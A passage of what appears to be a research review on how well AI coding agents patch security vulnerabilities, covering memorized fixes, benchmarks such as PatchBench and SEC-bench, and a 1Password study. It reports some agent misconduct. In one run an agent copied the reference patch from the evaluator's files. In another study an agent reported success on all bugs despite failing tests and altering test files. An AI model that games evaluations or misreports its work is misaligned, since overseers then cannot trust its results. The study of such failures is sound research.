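A model can learn a fix without seeing the commit or the bug report, because companies tend to train code models on recent copies of repositories, which contain the repaired code. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026; a different team from CrashLocator's) compared six collections of Python and Java bugs with The Stack v2, the largest public training set of code. The Stack v2 contained between 62% and 79% of the fixes, depending on the collection. The companies behind the strongest models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those models.

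### Measuring resemblance with DiffBLEU

A plain text comparison would miss many near-copies. In one SEC-bench task, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop limit. Shen and colleagues designed a similarity score, DiffBLEU, that gives less weight to such differences:

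DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.3 × BLEU_w(Δ_r, Δ_c) + 0.2 × Match_ast(C_r, C_c) + 0.2 × Match_df(C_r, C_c)

Δ_r is the developer patch and Δ_c the agent's patch. C_r and C_c are the pieces of surrounding code that bear on each patch. All four parts run from 0 to 1:

- **BLEU** measures how many short sequences of names, keywords and symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch.
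- **BLEU_w** does the same but gives keywords such as `if` more weight.
- **Match_ast** compares the structure of the surrounding code, such as its branches and loops.
- **Match_df** compares how values flow between the changed lines and the code around them.

Before comparing the patches, the tool removes comments, replaces literal numbers and text with placeholders, and separates added lines from deleted ones. An incorrect patch can therefore get a high score. In the invented record reader, for example, the checks `r->length > 15` and `r->length > 16` would look identical, although the first wrongly rejects a 16-character name.

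Shen and colleagues class a patch as memorized if it scores above 0.75. The two parts of the score that compare surrounding code together contribute at most 0.4, so even a patch that edits the right place needs more than 0.35 of the 0.6 available for its own text.

To set DiffBLEU's threshold, three security researchers compared 100 patches by another model, Kimi K2.6, with the developers' patches and judged whether each pair was substantially similar. When the team repeated the exercise on 100 new tasks to validate the threshold, DiffBLEU produced no false positives, and only 1.1% of the patches it classed as different were similar. DiffBLEU is therefore good at detecting resemblance, but these error rates don't measure how often resemblance comes from memory, because the reviewers weren't judging that.

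### Near-copies with and without an agent

Shen and colleagues tested three models in two ways. Working alone, the model received the code that the developers had changed, including the whole function around it, and wrote a patch without running anything. Working as an agent, it had the full repository and could test its patches. These are the shares of patches that scored above 0.75:

| Model | Alone | As an agent | Agent used |
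|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

The average rose from 11% to 25%. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent sees more of the code around the fault, which helps the model recall the fix.

The increase could also happen without agents remembering the published fixes. An agent can retry after a failed test, so it discards many faulty patches that a model working alone would submit. If working patches resemble the developers' more often than faulty ones do, the share of near-copies will rise. An agent can also read how the project handles errors elsewhere and follow the same conventions, which could make its patch more like the developers'.

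A patch in the wrong function will rarely look like the developers', so finding the right place matters too. But it can't explain why agents produced more near-copies than the models did on their own, because the models working on their own were given the right place.

Some fixes also have one natural form. Nobody has published a fix for the invented record reader, but many programmers would fix it by adding a line to `read_header` that rejects any length above 16. If two of them wrote that line independently, their fixes would score as near-copies.

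Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they don't claim to have identified memorized text. They say they want to raise awareness that models can train on old fixes and produce very similar patches without reasoning about the cause. "Near-copy" describes the measurement better than the label "memorized", which implies more than they claim.

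### Looking the fix up

An agent may also copy a fix that it found while working. Le and colleagues describe three runs in which Claude Code did this:

- For a bug in a Go package called xz, the agent searched the web, opened the developers' fix and cited it in its final message.
- For bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages, the bug report mentioned an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the Git history for that number, found a commit with the change it needed and followed it almost line for line.
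- For a null dereference in PHP, the agent could read the evaluator's files, which included the developer patch. Its edits were identical to that patch.

Le and colleagues point out that searching the history was a sensible way to investigate the bluemonday bug, and that a human developer would have done the same. The problem was that the history provided in the benchmark still contained the answer.

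Unlike a model working alone, an agent can also search the Git history that SEC-bench leaves in place, so looking up fixes may account for some of the rise from 11% to 25%. DiffBLEU can't distinguish a fix that an agent looked up from one that the model remembered.

### Bugs newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a fix that developers wrote after its training data ends. Comparing older and newer bugs therefore tests memorization more directly than only measuring how closely agents' patches resemble the published fixes.

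*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes Live-kBench, a benchmark that keeps adding newly discovered Linux kernel crashes. Its first release has 534 bugs. Developers fixed 218 of them by the end of January 2025, the published knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, and the other 316 later. An agent using that model tried to fix each bug ten times. A second model judged whether each patch had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix, ignoring small differences such as variable names.

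On average, 16.7% of patches for the older bugs matched the developers' patches, compared with 13.6% for the newer ones. The model could not have learned the newer fixes in training, so close matches do occur without memory. The 3.1-point difference might reflect some memory, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 25% for older bugs. This is the relative difference between 33.0% for older bugs and 26.3% for newer ones, counting a bug as matched if any of the ten attempts matched.

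These figures can't be subtracted from Shen and colleagues' 25%, because the bugs and the definition of a match are different. But SEC-bench needs a similar baseline from new vulnerabilities. Memory would explain little of the 25% if agents also produced near-copies for 20% of new vulnerabilities, but it could explain most of it if they did so for only 5%.

Lee and colleagues had made a small comparison of this kind for SEC-bench in 2025. They chose GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku because both models had early cutoffs, in September and August 2023, which left more newer bugs to test. For each model, they picked 15 vulnerabilities from before the cutoff and 15 from after it, using the dates on which the CVE numbers were reserved. With SWE-agent, the models patched the following numbers:

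| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |

Lee and colleagues found no significant difference between older and newer bugs (p = 0.27), but with 15 bugs in each group, the comparison could detect only a very large effect of memory. GPT-4o patched six of the newer bugs, so it would have had to patch 13 of the older ones for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

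Remembering the real fix also helps less under PoC replay than on a test that requires a root-cause fix. Both models are much weaker than the ones Shen and colleagues tested, so we can infer little about current agents from the result.

### How much memory could raise the scores

The near-copies can't explain most of Codex's 97.3% on SEC-bench. Even if all of them came from memory and Codex would have failed those tasks otherwise, it would still have scored about 75% without memorized fixes.

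Two other results suggest that agents don't copy most fixes. Le and colleagues note that an exact copy of the developers' fix should pass the developers' tests, but about a third of the crash-stopping patches from their newest model failed them. *MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026) makes a similar point about software that lets several parties compute a result without revealing their data to one another. Between 11% and 40% of the working patches failed a security check that the reference patches would have passed. Both results are still compatible with agents copying a quarter of their fixes.

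Memory can also help without producing a near-copy. A model may remember which function to change or what condition to check, and write the code in its own way. This weakens Fu and colleagues' argument that AgenticRepair writes new repairs instead of reproducing old ones. They found that none of its 298 SEC-bench patches exactly matched the reference patch, and that the average overlap between changed lines was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their measure compares whole lines, so a line with one renamed variable counts as different. The average overlap between the files changed was much higher, at 0.58.

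Wu and colleagues look for remembered fixes without comparing patches. They first check whether a model can complete unusual snippets from a project, which would suggest that it trained on that project. They then check whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. If both are true, they remove the task and recalculate the score.

On a 500-task version of SWE-bench, this lowered GPT-4's score from 22.4% to 12.9%, a relative fall of 42.5%. For the models released in 2025, the relative fall was between 5% and 15%. Memory may matter less for newer models, at least on ordinary Python bugs. Even these falls may overstate the effect of memory, because the remaining tasks were harder. For the top-scoring model, tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours made up 14% of the remaining set, up from 8% of the original.

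### Moving and rewriting old vulnerabilities

Bugs newer than a model's training data are the cleanest test, but there may not be many of them, and the next model may have trained on their fixes. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge had experts write new vulnerabilities by hand. Shen and colleagues consider this too expensive for a large benchmark. For PatchBench, they instead altered old vulnerabilities so that the published fixes would no longer work.

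The team first moved each vulnerability to a newer version of its project by reversing the developers' patch, which puts the fault back. They searched for the newest version where they could apply the reversed patch, compile the program and trigger the original sanitizer error with the PoC. The developers' patch also had to stop the crash in that version.

A remembered patch would still work after the vulnerability was moved to a newer version of the program. Moving it might even help a model that had trained on that version, which already contained the repaired code. So the team also rewrote the code around the fault without changing what it did. They renamed variables, changed the form of loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted distracting code. They also made a random structural change at each place the developers had edited, such as moving a condition into a new function. When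 a rewrite broke the program, they repaired it by hand.

In the invented record reader, this might mean renaming `length` to `count` and moving the loop's condition into a helper function. A remembered line that used `r->length` would no longer compile, but a model that remembered that `read_header` needs an upper limit could still use that knowledge.

*CausalRepair* (2026) uses the same approach for ordinary bugs, testing a repair tool on a rewritten version of Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. The tool repaired 289 of the rewritten bugs, while a baseline that used DeepSeek repaired 97. This suggests that the tool's lead doesn't depend on exact recall of published fixes, but results on the rewritten bugs alone can't show how much memory helped on the originals.

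On PatchBench, near-copies almost disappeared. Across the 213 tasks, Claude Code produced three patches that scored above 0.75 (1.4%), OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash produced two (0.9%), and Codex produced none.

The lower resemblance on PatchBench is what we would expect if the near-copies on SEC-bench had come from memory, but PatchBench differs in other ways that would also reduce resemblance. Its bugs are all off-stack, so agents are more likely to edit the wrong place. About 40% of the patches scored zero, which Shen and colleagues take to mean that they changed none of the locations changed by the reference patch. The reference patches also contain the rewritten code, so they may no longer look like what a programmer would naturally write. Running the same agents on the same bugs before and after the rewriting would separate these effects, but Shen and colleagues don't report that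 comparison.

The protection may not last, because future models could train on PatchBench itself. Shen and colleagues propose applying the same steps to newly discovered vulnerabilities to keep producing unfamiliar tasks.

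## How often agents' patches pass full testing

The best agent on PatchBench solved 126 of 213 tasks, or 59.2%, and 67 tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents. On SEC-bench, the best result rose from the 34.0% that Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 to 97.3% in 2026. PatchBench scores are a better guide to how well agents work out repairs because published fixes were of little direct use on it. Its tests are also much stricter.

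### Eleven agents on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues published these results in September 2026. Each task is a C or C++ bug that developers fixed outside the crash stack, and an agent solves it only if its patch passes all the security and behaviour checks described earlier. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of crash-stopping patches that also passed every other check.

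| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Solved | Crash-stopping patches that passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 53% |
| OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 52% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 57% |
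| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 59% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 44% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 44% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 54% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 64% |

The first and third agents are only five tasks apart, so the order of the top three means little. The gaps between models are larger. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash 13 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 10 points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

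The effect of the harness depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two more tasks in Codex than in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 more in Claude Code than in OpenHands.

Shen and colleagues ran every model at medium reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning a model does before it acts. Higher effort might have raised the scores, but they didn't test it.

### What a larger budget bought

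The $5 spending limit was one possible reason for the failures. Codex reached the limit on 6.6% of tasks, Claude Code on 8.9% and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash on 5.6%. Shen and colleagues reran all three with a $25 limit and saved each agent's patch after every $5 spent.

The extra money made little difference. Codex rose to 61.5%, a gain of five tasks, and did not improve after $15. Claude Code rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and the Gemini agent from 44.1% to 46.4%.

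With a $25 limit, each agent ran out of budget on at most 1.4% of tasks, so nearly all the remaining failures came from runs that ended for some other reason. A bigger budget gives an agent no new reason to doubt a patch that already compiles and stops the crash. The experiment doesn't show what agents would achieve if they were told to spend the extra money looking for PoC variants or comparing outputs.

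### Why general agents beat the competition systems

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, but on PatchBench all three did worse than general coding agents running on the same models. Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Atlantis also had four times the budget, because it runs four groups of agents at once and each group had $5.

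Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's result to its age. Its developers designed several of its patching agents around Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, which planned poorly, so they set much of the procedure in advance. One of these agents, Martian, is allowed to change only one function per patch. Another, MultiRetrieval, rewrites the whole patch from a fixed template on every attempt. Such rules helped weaker models follow the task, but they waste a stronger model's budget and stop it from exploring the code freely.

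The other two systems often produced no usable patch. RoboDuck ends its run if it can't apply a patch and has no earlier one in place, and also lets the model stop without a patch when its confidence is low. Buttercup uses a separate component to look up code for the model. In 23.5% of tasks, or about 50, that component failed to find the relevant code, and Buttercup then wrote no patch.

That one component may account for most of Buttercup's deficit. When Buttercup's patch stopped the crash, it passed the remaining checks 59% of the time, the same rate as OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, patches for the 50 missing tasks would have raised its score to about 57%, close to the leaders. This estimate is probably too high, since bugs whose code is hard to find are likely also harder to fix.

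*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Java. The study tested four kinds of system on 19 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The first was a fixed workflow that takes the model through set steps. The second was a single agent that chooses among tools made for patching. The third was a multi-agent system that divides the work among specialists, such as one for finding the root cause and one for writing the patch. The fourth was Claude Code, a general agent that can run any command.

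| System | With GPT-5 | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code's lead of three bugs over the next best system could easily be chance in so small a sample, but it fits the PatchBench results. Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation as Shen and colleagues, which is that Claude Code could write and run its own scripts to inspect the code, while the specialised systems had only the tools their designers had thought to include.

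Claude Code's flexibility required more tokens (the units in which models read and write text). It used about 100,000 to 370,000 tokens on most of the bugs it fixed, compared with 8,000 to 115,000 for the fixed workflow on the same model.

Claude Code also reported success on all 19 bugs. When Xu and colleagues ran the full tests, they found three cases where the patched program failed a test or the agent had altered the test files. One of the bugs Claude Code failed to fix was an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The program counted the colons in a server address, but it began each search at the start of the address, so it kept finding the same colon. A multi-agent system with GPT-5 fixed this by starting each search just after the previous colon. Claude Code stopped before testing its patch on every crashing input.

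### Retesting the competition's vulnerabilities

Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, reached a similar view of general agents. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), it tested ten combinations of model and harness, using the versions available in February 2026, on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge final. The crashes came from 14 C and 10 Java projects. Each agent had up to three attempts per crash. After every attempt, the evaluator compiled the program, ran the project's tests, replayed the crashing input, and sent any error back to the agent.

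Members of the team then read all 630 patches. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). In the 2025 review described earlier, experts accepted 33 of the patches that Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote for the same bugs.

Patches that passed the automatic tests also became more trustworthy. Reviewers accepted about 62% of them in 2025 and about 80% of those from the best combinations in 2026. About one in five passing patches from those combinations was therefore still wrong, and identifying them required careful reading.

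The reviewers classed 145 patches as wrong despite passing every automatic check. These are the reasons they gave, and some patches had more than one:

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the root cause | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak, or missed a necessary check | 28 |
| Relied on a function or type that was unsuitable, such as one returning a length that an attacker controls | 15 |
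| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Several agents correctly added a null check but made the function return early when the check failed, which skipped work the program still had to do. For a variant of a famous flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library, many agents restricted which protocols the program could use for remote lookups, when the right fix was to turn the lookups off.

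The 71% is higher than any score on PatchBench, although the models are older. Team Atlanta explain that the competition's organisers chose these bugs to cover a range of projects and types of flaw, not to be hard to patch. The agents also learned whether their patches had broken the project's tests, while PatchBench's agents had to run those tests themselves to find out. The grading was probably no easier than PatchBench's, because human reviewers can reject patches that automatic checks would pass.

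Team Atlanta conclude that the model matters more than the harness. Moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 clearly improved the results, while changing the harness usually made a difference of only a few patches. GitHub's Copilot did slightly better with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models than those companies' own agents did. The team ran each combination only once, so gaps of a few patches may be noise.

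Xu and colleagues argue almost the reverse of Team Atlanta's conclusion, that the design of a system dominates its reliability and cost. The two findings are compatible because Team Atlanta compared only general agents, which let the model decide what to read and run, while Xu and colleagues compared such an agent with systems that restrict the model. PatchBench includes both kinds of comparison. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the two general agents finished one point apart, while Buttercup and RoboDuck, which restrict the model, trailed them by 15 to 30 points. With Claude Opus 4.8, however, Claude Code and OpenHands finished nine points apart, which is harder to reconcile with Team Atlanta's conclusion.

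### Choosing among several patches

Different agents often fix different bugs. On PatchBench, the eleven agents between them solved 146 of the 213 tasks (68.5%), 20 more than Codex alone. The differences were larger among the weaker models of 2025. In the original *PATCHEVAL* experiments, the best model or agent repaired 53 of 230 vulnerabilities, but 98 were repaired by at least one model and only five by every model.

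A user would need some way to recognise the right patch. Team Atlanta collected patches that had passed the automatic tests and asked another agent, Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, to pick the one most likely to be correct, without giving it any further tests. Its choices were correct more often than any single agent's patches for almost every number of candidates from three to ten, and tied with the best agent's patches for the rest.

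Three candidate patches were generally enough, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result. Team Atlanta suggests that comparison itself helps, because a patch that only silences the crash looks weaker beside one that fixes the cause. Choosing among candidates can't help when all of them are wrong, as with PatchBench's 67 unsolved tasks.

### Go, JavaScript and Python

Agents score higher on one large benchmark outside C and C++. The project page for PatchEval-Verified, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports results for nine agents on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. Codex fixed 193 (83.9%) at the first attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol, 187 with GPT-5.5 and 185 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The lowest score was 144 (62.6%), for Qwen 3.7 Plus in the OpenCode harness.

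These bugs include cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people load. The agent starts from the vulnerability's public description instead of a crash report. That description may explain the flaw in words, which a call stack never does.

There are two reasons to treat the 83.9% with caution. The project page describes how the new tests check whether an attack still works, but not how thoroughly they check normal behaviour. It also warns that each container includes a file with a patch based on the original fix, and doesn't say whether the software removes that file before the agent starts. The instructions say that reference fixes should not be used as a source for repairs, but an agent that found the file could copy it. For some vulnerabilities a copy would fail, because the tests now require more than the original fix did.

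One of the same models scored lower on a much smaller Python benchmark. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) introduces this benchmark, CVE-Bench, which contains 20 vulnerabilities from late 2025 and early 2026. (Another repair benchmark has the same name.) Five models tried to fix each vulnerability from each of three descriptions. The first was the full security advisory. The second said what an attacker could do, but not where the flaw was. The third named the file and function but only hinted at what was wrong.

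| Model | Full advisory | Attack only | Location and hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 30 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 29 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 26 of 60 |
| Laguna XS.2 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 |
| Laguna M.1 | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 19 of 60 |

The three OpenAI models are statistically indistinguishable, although GPT-5.5 cost about 12 times as much per run as GPT-5.4 mini. Across all five models, agents succeeded in 49 of 100 runs with the full advisory, 39 with the attack alone and 36 with the location. Agents told where to look were therefore no more successful than agents told only what the attack did.

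A patch had to pass hidden security tests and the project's existing tests. Claude Sonnet wrote the security tests from the advisory, the original code and the developers' fix, and the benchmark's developer confirmed that each test failed before the fix and passed after it. Five of these tests still rejected valid repairs, and correcting them raised each model's score by three to seven points.

GPT-5.5's 50% pass rate probably understates what the model can do. Agents had at most 20 turns and no command line, because the developer wanted to stop them from finding the real fix in the Git history or online. GPT-5.5 spent many of its turns reading, and in at least 16 of its 30 failures it never edited a file. In one run, it correctly worked out that python-multipart, a library for handling web uploads, needed limits on the number and size of headers. It added settings for those limits on its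 last turn, so it had no turns left to make the program enforce them.

Other failures would be easy to miss. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, made too many exceptions to its check for forged requests. GPT-5.4 mini found the right file and removed one exception, but left the one that attackers could use. The patch still passed all the project's existing tests.

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Kumushi's) is the oldest of these experiments and has the lowest scores. It tested twelve models on 23 Python vulnerabilities. The best model fixed five (21.7%), and the average was about 7%.

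Those scores were low even though a patch only had to stop the original attack, a test similar to PoC replay. The models in the main experiment received only the vulnerable source files, with no description of the flaw, and had to write a patch without running anything. Most failures began with a wrong guess about where the flaw was, and some models often answered that there was no vulnerability. Telling the models the type of flaw helped only slightly. When models could revise their patches over several rounds, more patches applied cleanly, but the final scores stayed low.

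### Linux kernel crashes

The matches Huang and colleagues counted on Live-kBench also give a rough measure of success on Linux kernel crashes. The agent with Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix at least once in ten attempts for 29% of all 534 bugs.

Counting only the patches that match the developers' fixes gives a lower bound on the agent's success, because a good repair can look different from the developers'. This assumes that the model judging the patches identified matches correctly and that the developers' fixes were sound. Counting every patch that stops the crash would give an upper bound, because it would include patches that fix only the symptom.

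### Why the scores can't be averaged

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.3% on SEC-bench, 83.9% on PatchEval-Verified and 59.2% on PatchBench. GPT-5.5 scored 81.3% on PatchEval-Verified and 50% on CVE-Bench. Because an average would mostly reflect which benchmarks were included, the table gives the best result on each benchmark and the conditions under which it was achieved.

| Benchmark | Date | Best result | Bugs | What the agent started with | How a patch passed |
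|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBench | September 2026 | 59.2%, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 off-stack bugs in C and C++ | Sanitizer report and PoC | PoC variants, output comparison and unit tests |
| PatchEval-Verified | July 2026 or later | 83.9%, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 230 in Go, JavaScript and Python | Public description | Revised attack tests |
| CVE-Bench | June 2026 | 50%, GPT-5.5 | 20 in Python | Advisory, attack or location | Hidden security tests and existing tests |
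| Xu and colleagues | March 2026 | 84%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 planted in Java | Crash, PoC and the change that introduced the bug | PoC replay and functional tests |
| Team Atlanta | February 2026 | About 71%, best combinations | 63 planted in C and Java | Crash log and PoC | PoC replay, existing tests and expert review |
| VulnRepairEval | September 2025 | 21.7%, best of twelve models | 23 in Python | The vulnerable files | Original attack fails |

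Leaving out on-stack bugs, which made up 69% of the enlarged SEC-bench, probably lowers PatchBench's scores. Shen and colleagues report no score for these bugs under the full checks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The strictness of the test can matter even more. With PoC replay alone, Codex scored 97.3% on SEC-bench and 97.2% on PatchBench, so crashes from PatchBench's off-stack bugs were no harder for Codex to stop. PatchBench's stricter checks lowered the score for the same patches by 38 points.

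Both the language and the agents' starting information differed, so the difference between 84% and 59% doesn't show that Java bugs are easier to repair. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agents repairing Java bugs could see the code change that had introduced each vulnerability, which greatly narrows the search. PatchBench's agents had to search a whole project from a stack that omitted the function the developers had fixed. The Java score also comes from only 19 bugs, so each bug moves it by about five points.

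None of these results covers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 5.2, or Google's Gemini 4. In the OpenHands harness, the stronger model from each company solved 10 to 16 percentage points more of PatchBench than the weaker one, so the newest models may well solve more than 59%. The 67 tasks that no agent solved would be a good test of them, because the larger budget helped the models that Shen and colleagues tried very little.

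## Results on recent and unpatched vulnerabilities

Tests on vulnerabilities that are still open, or that developers fixed only weeks ago, avoid most of the memory problem described earlier, because the agent has had little or no chance to see a fix it could copy. There are few such tests, and people or models usually have to judge the patches, so the results are easier to dispute.

### Forty-five bugs with no fix

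Zhang and colleagues tested CodeRover-S, their agent that lists the functions a program ran before it crashed, on bugs that maintainers had not yet fixed. OSS-Fuzz had made these bugs public between January and April 2025. After dropping those they couldn't reproduce and those outside C and C++, they had 45 bugs in 28 projects.

| Stage | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Tried | 45 |
| Patch stopped the crash | 33 |
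| Researchers judged the patch correct | 12 |
| Bug still open, so they submitted the patch | 9 |
| Maintainers merged the patch | 5 |

The agent stopped 73% of the crashes from recent and unpatched vulnerabilities, close to its 72% on old ARVO bugs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Remembering fixes therefore probably did little to raise its score on the old bugs, at least under PoC replay, which is a weak test. Only 12 of the 33 patches (36%) passed a careful review, compared with 40 of 88 (45%) for the old bugs, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the rejected patches for old bugs handled the PoC but missed similar inputs, such as strings containing only spaces. Others changed logic unrelated to the vulnerability.

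The five merged patches went into Assimp, Fluent Bit, LibTIFF and ReadStat, and each was submitted with a note that an LLM agent had written it. Of the other four patches, two were for bugs that other developers fixed first, and two were for projects that no longer seemed active. Maintainers didn't reject any of these four for poor quality.

A person had to read all 33 patches to find the 12 correct ones, so the researchers also tested whether a model could do the sorting. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all 12 correct patches but also 9 of the 21 incorrect ones. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort accepted 8 of the correct patches and 8 of the incorrect ones. Screening with Sonnet would have left 21 patches to read without losing a correct one, but a person would still have had to find the 9 incorrect patches among them.

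### The 1Password study

A larger and more recent test comes from 1Password, which sells password managers and other access-control software. In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on six serious vulnerabilities for *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the first paper from the company's new research team.

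| Software | What an attacker could do | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a Java framework for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 26 March |
| ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 7 April |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | Run code through instructions hidden in text | 23 April |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges from an ordinary account | 29 April |
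| Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox | 12 May |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 12 May |

The researchers chose recent vulnerabilities so that the models were unlikely to have trained on the fixes. Hoodlet says in an interview, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), that studies of bugs six to eighteen months old can give an artificial sense of success because the models may have trained on the fixes. The researchers also required the official fix to be complex, with substantial changes across several files, functions or code paths, so the six cases are harder than an average vulnerability.

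Each model worked in three modes: writing a patch in one go, revising its patch with help from a validator, and exploring freely. Nine prompts for each vulnerability varied the style of the request, the instructions, and how complete and correct the information was. With 20 attempts at every combination, the two models produced 6,480 patches. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080.

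1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a revised account of the study, gives these results:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability with no wrong change in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed it, but wrongly changed behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be in the first group. Patches in the second group had flaws like those described earlier for memory errors, such as rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones.

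Even some of the successful patches were fragile. More than a third of the patches in the first two groups blocked the route to a dangerous operation instead of removing the operation. Spring AI, for example, passed user input to an evaluator that could run it as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input, which might stop the known attack but not a differently written one. A sound fix would replace the evaluator with a restricted version. By the standard used for root-cause fixes in C programs, the 26.0% may be too high.

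An attempt cost $2.11 on average with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. If 26% of the patches are good, each good one costs roughly $8 to $11, plus the cost of identifying it.

### Trail of Bits' reply

The security consultancy Trail of Bits (2026) replied in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It made four main objections to using the 26% as a guide to ordinary patching:

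- **Difficult bugs.** The researchers had selected for complex fixes, and the success rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities.
- **Wrong instructions.** Two of the nine prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix. They account for 22% of the data.
- **No testing.** One of the three modes did not let the agent build or run code. It accounts for 36% of the data.
- **Default settings.** ChatGPT 5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort and Claude Opus 4.8 at high, and neither ran at its highest setting.

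The first objection matters most to anyone who wants a general success rate. Thousands of attempts make the estimate for each bug more precise, but they cover only six bugs. Trail of Bits puts the standard error of the average at about nine percentage points. With so few bugs, the rate for other vulnerabilities of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%.

The use of default settings is a weaker objection, since many developers use them. Wrong instructions are also realistic, because bug reports can misidentify a cause. But an average over good and bad instructions depends on how many of each the researchers included, so it makes more sense to report the results for each separately.

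Trail of Bits reanalysed the 3,067 attempts in which the agent could run code and wasn't told to apply a wrong fix. In these, 2,634 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers had supplied. Trail of Bits acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't prove that the vulnerability is fully fixed.

| | 1Password's 26% | Trail of Bits' 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Patches counted | 6,080, under all conditions | 3,067, under better conditions |
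| What counts as success | All known attack routes closed and no wrong change in behaviour | The supplied exploit no longer works |

The 86% and 26% figures are compatible because the first is close to a PoC replay score, while the second is an attempt to measure complete repairs. Codex's scores on PatchBench show a similar gap between PoC replay and full testing.

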